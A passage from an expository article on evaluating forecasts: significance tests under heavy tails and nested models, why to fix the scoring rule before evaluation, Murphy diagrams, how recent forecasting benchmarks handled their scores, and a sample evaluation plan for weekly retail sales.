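| 1.7 | 11% | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| 1.9 | 8% | 6% | 5% | 4% |

When extreme differences of both signs were equally common, the Diebold–Mariano test was wrong only 3% to 8% of the time. Relative error tends to produce extreme differences mostly of one sign. If model A usually forecasts higher than model B, nearly all the extreme differences count against A. Most test periods contain too few of them, so the false results mostly favor A.

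Subsampling replaces the 1.96 cut-off with one taken from the data. The analyst divides the sum of the loss differences by the square root of the sum of their squares, first for the whole test and then for every run of about 1.5√n consecutive periods. If the ratio for the whole test is more extreme than nearly all of the ratios for the short runs, the difference is significant. In the table, the method works well for a tail index of 1.5 or more but needs a very long test when the index is close to 1.

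Frederiksen and colleagues compared ten methods for forecasting one-day losses on the South Korean won over 6,333 days. By the standard test, one model was significantly better than all nine others. When they corrected the test by subsampling, they found no significant evidence that simple forecasts from a rolling window of past returns were worse than any of the more sophisticated ones.

When the tail index is below 1, the expected loss difference is infinite or undefined, and the ratio stops growing as more data are added. The index is 0.5 in Gneiting's simulation, so even the hundredfold gap between the optimist's MRPE and the pessimist's would probably not have been significant.

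An analyst with only 50 or 100 forecasts and some actual values near zero should therefore not rely on either version of the test for MRPE. She can instead use a sign test, which counts the periods in which each model's forecast was closer to the actual value. With 50 independent periods, a model needs to be closer in at least 33 for a significant result at the 5% level. The count is the same for squared and relative error, and small actual values can't distort it. But a model can get a significant result by being slightly closer in 33 periods even if it is far worse in the other 17.

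### Nested models

MSPE has a different problem when one model contains the other. Suppose the smaller model forecasts sales from last month's sales, and the larger one adds the temperature. If temperature has no effect, its true coefficient is zero and both models are correct. But the larger model has to estimate that coefficient from limited data and will get a value such as 0.1 or −0.2, which adds noise to its forecasts. If the noise typically moves the forecasts by 1 unit and the smaller model's MSPE is 25, the larger model's is about 26.

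Write e₁ for the smaller model's error, y − x₁, and e₂ for the larger model's, y − x₂. Expanding the square gives

e₁² − e₂² = −2e₁(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ − x₂)²

If temperature is useless, the smaller model's error is unrelated to the gap between the forecasts, so the first term averages about zero. The second term is never positive, so it counts against the larger model. Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, therefore subtract the squared gap from the larger model's squared error:

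adjusted difference = e₁² − [e₂² − (x₁ − x₂)²]

The analyst averages this over the test period and divides the average by its standard error, as before. She is asking only whether the larger model is better, so the cut-off is 1.645 at the 5% level and 1.282 at the 10% level.

In 48 sets of simulations of one-step-ahead forecasts, Clark and West checked how often each test at the 10% level wrongly favored the larger model. The median rate was 0.8% without the adjustment and 8% with it. A test that almost never wrongly favors the larger model also tends to miss real improvements. In a simulation resembling monthly stock returns, where the extra variable helped a little, the test with 360 forecasts detected the improvement 3% of the time without the adjustment and 19% with it.

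They also forecast US economic growth one quarter ahead from 1985 to 2004. The smaller model used only the previous quarter's growth and had an MSPE of 3.89. The larger model added an index of economic activity and had an MSPE of 3.93, so it appeared slightly worse. The adjustment subtracts about 1 from the larger model's MSPE, and the ratio becomes 2.07, which is significant evidence that the index helps to predict growth.

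Someone who had used the larger model's forecasts over those 20 years would still have had an MSPE of 3.93. The adjusted test checks whether the extra variable has predictive value, while the unadjusted scores measure how well the forecasts did with coefficients estimated from the available data. Demetrescu, Hanck and Hoga (2026), in *A robust test for equal predictive accuracy*, describe this as the difference between evaluating a model and evaluating a complete forecasting method. A shopkeeper choosing which forecasts to use when ordering stock needs to evaluate the complete method. The adjustment also depends on expanding a square, so it can't be used for MRPE.

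### Which scores detect a better model

Telling the same models apart can take much more data with one score than with another, even when both scores have the same target. Patton and Sheppard (2007), in *Evaluating Volatility and Correlation Forecasts*, tested this for volatility with six scores from Patton's family of scores for the mean, including squared error and QLIKE.

One study simulated daily returns and compared two forecasts of the next day's variance. Both contained some random error, but one had the right dynamics, while the other let the effect of past shocks fade too quickly or too slowly. The study then measured the power of the Diebold–Mariano test, meaning how often it detected the better forecast, after correcting for differences in false positives. Results were plotted for four settings, using 100 or 250 days and two measures of actual volatility. QLIKE had the highest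 power in three of them. Power dropped markedly for scores that give volatile days a lot of weight.

A likely reason is that a few volatile days dominate the squared-error differences, which raises their standard error. Patton and Sheppard note that real returns are more extreme than the normally distributed shocks they simulated, so the difference may be larger in real markets. When squared returns stand in for actual volatility, the test with squared error requires returns to have a little more than eight finite moments, which means the average of their eighth power must be finite. Frederiksen and colleagues cite research that puts the tail index of stock returns at about 3, far too low to meet this requirement.

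These results are a good reason to prefer QLIKE for volatility, but they do not show that it is more powerful for every series. If errors are about the same size at all levels, squared error does not have this disadvantage. Better measurements also increased power considerably. In a related test of whether a single volatility forecast was accurate, 100 days of half-hourly returns gave about as much power as 1,000 days of daily returns.

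The test also has little power when A is better in some periods and B in others. If A is better in the first half of the test period and B is better by the same amount in the second, the average difference is zero. Demetrescu and colleagues instead average the differences over short moving windows and test the largest of these averages. They found that professional forecasters of the US economy typically beat simple statistical methods mainly in recessions, an advantage that a test of the overall average often misses.

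With many models, some pairs will differ significantly by chance. Twelve equally good models form 66 pairs, and at the 5% level about three will appear to differ. A model confidence set avoids picking a winner from these pairwise tests. It starts with all the models and repeatedly removes the worst one until those that remain no longer differ significantly.

### Significant results in opposite directions

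A significant difference shows that one model is better under the chosen score, which may be the wrong score for the purpose. For example, one of the two models of the shopkeeper's sales always forecasts 10 and the other always forecasts 29. Over 50 independent months, the Diebold–Mariano ratio would typically be about 3.2 in favor of 29 under squared error and about 3.4 in favor of 10 under relative error. Both differences are significant, and each model is in fact better under the score that favors it.

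Barendse and Patton (2022) test two models under a family of scores at once, so the result depends less on any single score. The analyst still has to choose the family, and a significance test cannot determine whether the shopkeeper needs the mean of her sales or a much lower number.

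## Choosing the score before the evaluation

An analyst who has already seen the results can often determine which forecaster wins by choosing the score. In Gneiting's simulation, each of the three forecasters came first on at least one standard score and could truthfully have reported that result.

The harm from choosing a score late depends on why the models differ. Suppose two models are equally good, and an analyst tests them under both squared and relative error and reports whichever difference is more significant. With normal errors and steady actual values, her chance of finding a significant difference rises only from 5% to about 7%, because the two scores usually agree. With the heavier-tailed errors that made the scores disagree 22% of the time, it rises to about 8%. Choosing between two scores therefore adds little to the chance of a false result, but an analyst who can also choose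 the test period, the products and the treatment of zeros has many more chances to find one. Ten unrelated tests at the 5% level produce at least one false result 40% of the time.

The harm is much greater when the models have different targets, like the shopkeeper's constant forecasts of 29 and 10. Each forecast is significantly better under its own score, so the choice of score determines which model wins.

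Choosing the score late is also unfair to the forecasters. Engelberg, Manski and Williams, quoted by Gneiting, point out that users of economic forecasts sometimes assume they are getting means, although nobody asked for them. Some forecasters may report medians and others the most likely value. Those who fear one kind of error more than the other may report a quantile, such as the level that sales have a 75% chance of staying below. An evaluator who later applies squared error will mistake these different interpretations of the question for differences in skill.

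### Announcing a score or naming a target

Gneiting gives evaluators two ways to avoid this. They can announce the score before anyone forecasts, so that each forecaster can work out which number has the best expected score. Or they can ask for a feature of the predictive distribution, such as the mean, and use a score that is consistent for it.

Announcing the score works well for software, which can minimize almost any formula, but people often find a named target easier. A sales manager can understand a request for the level that sales are equally likely to exceed or fall short of, but few managers could work out the best forecast under relative error in their heads. Gneiting argues that if a competition uses scores with different targets, the organizers should let participants submit a separate forecast for each.

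The US Census Bureau planned to judge one set of population estimates by both squared and percentage error, without choosing a single score or specifying a target for the estimates. Gneiting suggests that administrative or political leaders should give the Bureau's scientists a target.

Even when the best estimates under the two measures are nearly the same, the measures weight counties very differently. Suppose the estimate for a county of 10 million people is off by 1%, or 100,000 people, and the estimate for a county of 10,000 is off by 10%, or 1,000 people. The large county's squared error is 10,000 times the small county's, while its relative error is a tenth of the small county's. If the Bureau could improve only one of the two estimates, it would choose the large county's under squared error and the small county's under relative error.

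Telling the staff to estimate the mean would not settle which county's estimate to improve, since they would be estimating the mean in both counties. That choice depends on what the estimates are for, such as dividing up public money, which is a good reason for leaders rather than statisticians to make it.

### Two scores with the same target

Naming the target would be enough if forecasts were ideal. *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) cites a proof by Holzmann and Eulert that if two forecasters both make ideal use of what they know, and one knows everything the other knows and more, the better-informed forecaster has the better expected score under every score consistent for the target. But the paper also cites Patton's point that real forecasts are hardly ever ideal, so the ranking may depend on which consistent score the evaluator uses.

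The toy shop shows how this happens. Its expected sales are 100 in each of the 48 ordinary weeks and 1,000 in each of the four Christmas weeks. Model A is right in ordinary weeks and too low at Christmas, and model B is the reverse. The last two columns show how much each model's expected total score for the year exceeds that of a forecaster who always reports the mean.

| | Forecast in ordinary weeks | Forecast in Christmas weeks | Extra squared error | Extra QLIKE |
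|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 100 | 900 | 40,000 | 0.02 |
| Model B | 80 | 1,000 | 19,200 | 1.29 |

Squared error and QLIKE are both consistent for the mean, and a forecaster who reported 100 and 1,000 would do best under either. Of these two imperfect models, however, B does better under squared error and A does better under QLIKE, and more data would not change that. A modeler who knew only that the target was the mean could not tell whether to improve the forecasts for ordinary weeks or for Christmas. The evaluator should therefore name the exact score as well as the target.

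### Murphy diagrams

Sometimes one model is better under every score consistent for the target, and then the exact choice doesn't matter. Ehm and colleagues provide a way to check. They consider an investor who can pay a fixed amount θ now for an unknown revenue y later, and who invests only if the forecast x is above θ. If the forecast and the revenue turn out to be on the same side of θ, she made the right decision. If they are on opposite sides, she either lost money or missed a profit, and the amount is |y − θ|. This gives what they call an elementary score:

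S(x, y) = |y − θ| if θ is between x and y, and 0 otherwise

They prove that, under mild conditions, every score consistent for the mean is a weighted sum of these elementary scores over all possible thresholds θ. Choosing among such scores therefore means choosing how much weight to give each threshold.

| Score | Weight on threshold θ |
|---|---|
| Squared error | The same for every θ |
| y log(y/x) − y + x | Proportional to 1/θ |
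| QLIKE | Proportional to 1/θ² |

These weights explain the toy shop's reversal. Model B leads to wrong decisions at thresholds between 80 and 100, and model A at thresholds between 900 and 1,000. Squared error weights all thresholds equally, so A's mistakes count for more because their range is five times as wide. QLIKE gives a threshold of 100 a hundred times the weight of a threshold of 1,000, so B's mistakes count for more.

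A Murphy diagram plots each model's average elementary score against θ. If one model's curve is never above the other's, that model does at least as well on the test data under every score consistent for the mean. The curves are straight lines between consecutive forecast or actual values, so a program needs to compare them only at those values and just below them.

If the curves cross, the diagram shows which decisions each model is better for. Suppose the toy shop hires extra staff whenever it expects to sell more than 950 units. It would hire for Christmas if it used model B's forecast of 1,000, but not if it used model A's forecast of 900. B is better for that decision, even though A scores better on QLIKE.

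Ehm and colleagues also build diagrams for the median. They replace the investment with an even-money bet on whether the actual value will exceed θ, so every wrong decision costs the same. The analyst still has to name the target first, because the mean and the median have different diagrams. She also has to decide which thresholds matter before seeing the curves. If two curves cross and she then picks the range where her favorite forecast has the lower one, she is choosing the score after the results.

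Ehm and colleagues apply the method to two ways of forecasting wind speed at a wind farm and draw 95% confidence bands around the difference between the curves. Each band applies to a single threshold, so with many thresholds, a few bands may exclude zero by chance. If one forecast appears better over only a narrow range of thresholds, that is weak evidence of a real difference.

### Reporting several scores

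Fildes and Goodwin's (2007) forecasting principles for organizations include using several measures of accuracy. A single average can hide a lot about a model's errors, and a model that does well on several measures is less likely to have benefited from a quirk in one of them. Gneiting agrees, as long as all the measures are consistent for the same target.

When that condition holds, a disagreement between scores is informative. If squared error and QLIKE rank the toy shop's models differently, the shopkeeper learns that one model is better in ordinary weeks and the other at Christmas. A disagreement between MSPE and MRPE, however, might mean only that one model forecasts the mean and the other forecasts a lower number.

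When an evaluation uses several scores, the plan should name one primary score that decides the comparison and use the others to help interpret the result. Otherwise, if a company announces four scores and each of two models does better on two of them, someone must still decide which score counts, and by then everyone knows which model does better on each score.

### How recent benchmarks have handled the choice

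A public benchmark needs a score before most of the models it will rank exist, and that score may have to change later. *GIFT-Eval* (Aksu, Woo and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 23 datasets and 144,000 series for pretrained forecasting models. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lists GIFT-Eval's scores as MAPE and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which rates a whole predictive distribution.

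Salesforce's *GIFT-Eval* leaderboard has since moved from MAPE to MASE. The note on the code change reads "change to MASE and geometric mean to aggregate results" and includes no reason. The repository's public update log begins in July 2025. In it, Salesforce AI Research attributes a new column that ranks models by MASE to requests for fairer comparisons, but does not explain why MAPE was no longer suitable.

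The change is easy to defend because sales data often contain zeros, which MASE can handle, but an outsider can't tell whether the organizers compared the two rankings before switching. A dated explanation showing both rankings would have made this clear. One good safeguard is that every entrant submits a file with 11 measures for each task, so anyone can rank the models by a measure other than the official score. The file lists the squared errors of the mean and median forecasts separately.

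#### Which observations count

*HopFormer* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests a model that combines regressions with a pretrained neural network. Which observations each score covers depends only on the data, not on any model's forecasts. MASE covers every series whose past values give a usable denominator, which is 189 of 198 series in a set of grocery sales. MAPE covers every actual value that is not exactly zero. If a model fails to produce a forecast, the evaluation stops with an error instead of dropping that period without warning. These rules ensure that all models are scored on the same periods. Some software does not ensure this when a relative error is 0/0.

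The rules do not make MAPE stable, because values just above or below zero still count. One dataset contains hourly electricity prices, some of them zero or negative. The models forecast these prices a day at a time. HopFormer's MAPE on them averaged 34%, with a standard deviation across days of 162%. Its MASE averaged 0.52, with a standard deviation of 0.41.

HopFormer had a lower average MAPE than nine of its ten neural-network rivals on these prices, but none of the nine differences was significant. On MASE, it was significantly better than five of the ten, and those results held when Zhang and colleagues varied their test's settings. Fixing the rule in advance made the comparison fair, but MAPE still varied too much to distinguish the models.

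Wen and colleagues have a stricter rule. Their benchmark collects forecasts before the actual values exist, and they state that they report MAPE only for series that stay away from zero. Yet their results include MAPEs for the water level in San Francisco, a series whose sampled values run from −0.04 to 1.84. The MAPEs for this series range from 28% to 186%.

The water level series affects the overall ranking by MAPE. Across ten datasets, TimesFM-2.5 has an average rank of 3.85 and another pretrained model, TiRex, has 4.30. If we apply the rule and leave out the water level, TimesFM-2.5 has 4.17 and TiRex has 4.11, so they swap second and third place. The gap is too small to matter in itself, but a reader who trusted the rule would expect the water level to have no influence. Such a rule is safer when written as a test that a program can apply, such as "no past value below 5% of the median",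 and published with a list of the series that pass.

#### Matching the forecasts to the score

Wen and colleagues score each model's mean forecast by squared error and its median forecast by MAPE. This is close to Gneiting's advice to allow a separate forecast for each target, and it takes no extra work when a model supplies a whole distribution. But the median minimizes expected absolute error, not expected relative error, so it is not the best forecast to score by MAPE.

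Announcing a score before the evaluation helps only if the modelers then adjust their forecasts to it. Zhang and colleagues had a main score in mind from the start, since they used MASE to choose every model's settings, but they kept each model's usual training method. Six of the ten competing models were trained on squared error, while HopFormer's forecast is a median, which suits MASE. On skewed data, this gives HopFormer some advantage unrelated to how well it uses the information.

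#### Choices other than the score

An author can also choose which results to show. Zhang and colleagues disclose that they narrowed their main tables after seeing the results. They moved two simulated sales datasets, on which HopFormer did relatively poorly, to an appendix. They also moved several rival models there, including the pretrained model Chronos-2, which had a significantly lower MASE than HopFormer on three of the four datasets where they tested it.

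The appendix contains all the figures, so readers can correct for the rivals left out of the main tables. Zhang and colleagues also kept the significance threshold required for all 252 comparisons in their original plan, so the omissions did not make significance easier to reach. Fixing only the score in advance would not have prevented this narrowing, so a plan should also list the models and datasets that the main results will cover.

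These benchmarks show what can go wrong when scoring rules are loose. They don't measure how much strict rules improve people's choices, because they did not compare models chosen under a score fixed in advance with models chosen under a score picked later. The case for choosing the score early therefore rests mainly on the incentives and the arithmetic.

### What to decide, and in what order

Each decision below depends on the ones before it, so the order matters. An analyst who chooses the score first will tend to pick her software's default.

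1. Write down who will use the forecast, for what decision, and what a miss costs in each direction.
2. Derive the target from those costs. If forecasts must add up, or if the cost grows with the square of the error, the target is the mean. If every unit of error costs the same in both directions, it is the median.
3. Count the zeros, negative values and missing values in the past data, for each series separately.
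4. Choose one score that is consistent for the target and works on such data, and write out its formula, including any constants.
5. Decide what happens when an actual value is zero or missing, and when a model fails to produce a forecast.
6. Set the weight of each series.
7. Name the benchmark, which should normally be the method already in use.
8. Specify the significance test, the number of periods, and what the organization will do if the difference is not significant.
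9. List the secondary scores.

The second step may rule out both MSPE and MRPE. Suppose each unsold unit costs a shop $2 and each lost sale costs it $6. The best order is then the level that demand has a 6/(2 + 6) = 75% chance of not exceeding. The usual score for such a quantile, given by Ehm and colleagues, adds 0.75 for each unit by which the forecast is too low and 0.25 for each unit by which it is too high, which equals the shop's cost divided by eight. The shop should compare its models by that score and doesn't need MSPE or MRPE.

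Before looking at the test data, the analyst should run the whole plan on earlier data, using the benchmark and a naive forecast. This trial run can reveal problems such as a zero denominator while she can still fix them without knowing which model the fix will favor. She should also date the plan and give a copy to someone with no stake in the result.

### A plan for weekly sales with 8% zeros

A chain of garden centers sells 200 products and has three years of weekly sales figures, 8% of which are zero. It wants to know whether a new model should replace its exponential smoothing, and it holds back the last 52 weeks for the comparison. Its evaluation plan might look like this.

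| Decision | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Use and costs | Buyers order from the product forecasts, and the finance office adds them up to set a weekly budget |
| Target | Mean, because the forecasts must add up |
| Past data | No negative values; 20 products have 60% zeros, and the other 180 have about 2% |
| Primary score | Squared error divided by the product's average squared weekly change in the first 104 weeks |
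| Zeros | Keep every week in which the product was on sale |
| Missing values | For all models, leave out weeks when the product was out of stock throughout; a model that skips a forecast must rerun the whole test |
| Weights | Each product's share of revenue in the first 104 weeks |
| Benchmark | The current exponential smoothing |
| Test | Diebold–Mariano test on 52 weekly averages at the 5% level; keep the current method unless the new one is significantly better |
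| Secondary scores | Average signed error, y log(y/x) − y + x, and a Murphy diagram for the mean |

Only 8% of the data overall are zeros, but they would make the MRPE unusable. All 20 slow sellers would almost certainly have at least one zero in the test year, as would about 124 of the other 180 products if their zeros fall at random. The MRPE would then be infinite or undefined for about 144 of the 200 products.

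Leaving out the zeros would reward forecasts that are too high, as it did for the spare part. For a slow seller that averages 2 units a week but sells in 40% of weeks, the best-scoring forecast would rise to 5 units, and the finance office would budget for two and a half times the true sales.

A recorded zero may also mean that the product was not on the shelf, in which case it provides no information about demand. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues had no entry for four Christmas days in their grocery data, and treated them as missing rather than as days without sales. The chain needs stock records to distinguish an empty shelf from a lack of demand. If it has none, its plan should say that it is forecasting recorded sales rather than demand.

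During the trial run, the chain looks for products with tiny denominators, such as one that sold a single unit in two years. It can list these separately and compare the models' errors on them in plain units, as long as it draws up the list from past data alone.

The test data contain 10,400 forecasts (200 products × 52 weeks), but a test that treated them as independent would greatly overstate the certainty of its result. A warm weekend raises the sales of most garden products, so the errors within a week are related. The chain therefore averages the loss differences over products first and tests the 52 weekly averages. Zhang and colleagues take the same precaution by keeping all the series from a period together when they resample.

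The trial run also shows whether 52 weeks are enough. Suppose its weekly loss differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, and the smallest lead that would justify the cost of switching is 0.05. If the weeks are independent, a new model with exactly that lead has a 67% chance of a significant result in 52 weeks and an 80% chance in 71. The chain could hold back 71 weeks, leaving 85 for fitting the models and calculating the denominators and weights, or it could keep to 52 and accept a one-in-three chance of missing a lead of 0.05. Either choice is reasonable if the chain makes it before the test. Adding weeks afterwards because the result was nearly significant would give a model that is no better than the old one extra chances to pass.

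If managers still ask for a percentage, the chain can report the pooled percentage error over all products, using each model's median forecast if it has one. The plan should state that this figure will not affect the choice.

If the secondary scores favor a different model, the chain should still choose by the primary score, though the disagreement may be a good reason to change the next plan. If the chain finds a real mistake in this plan during the test, such as a product that appears twice under different codes, it should correct the mistake, record the date and the reason, and publish the results both with and without the correction.
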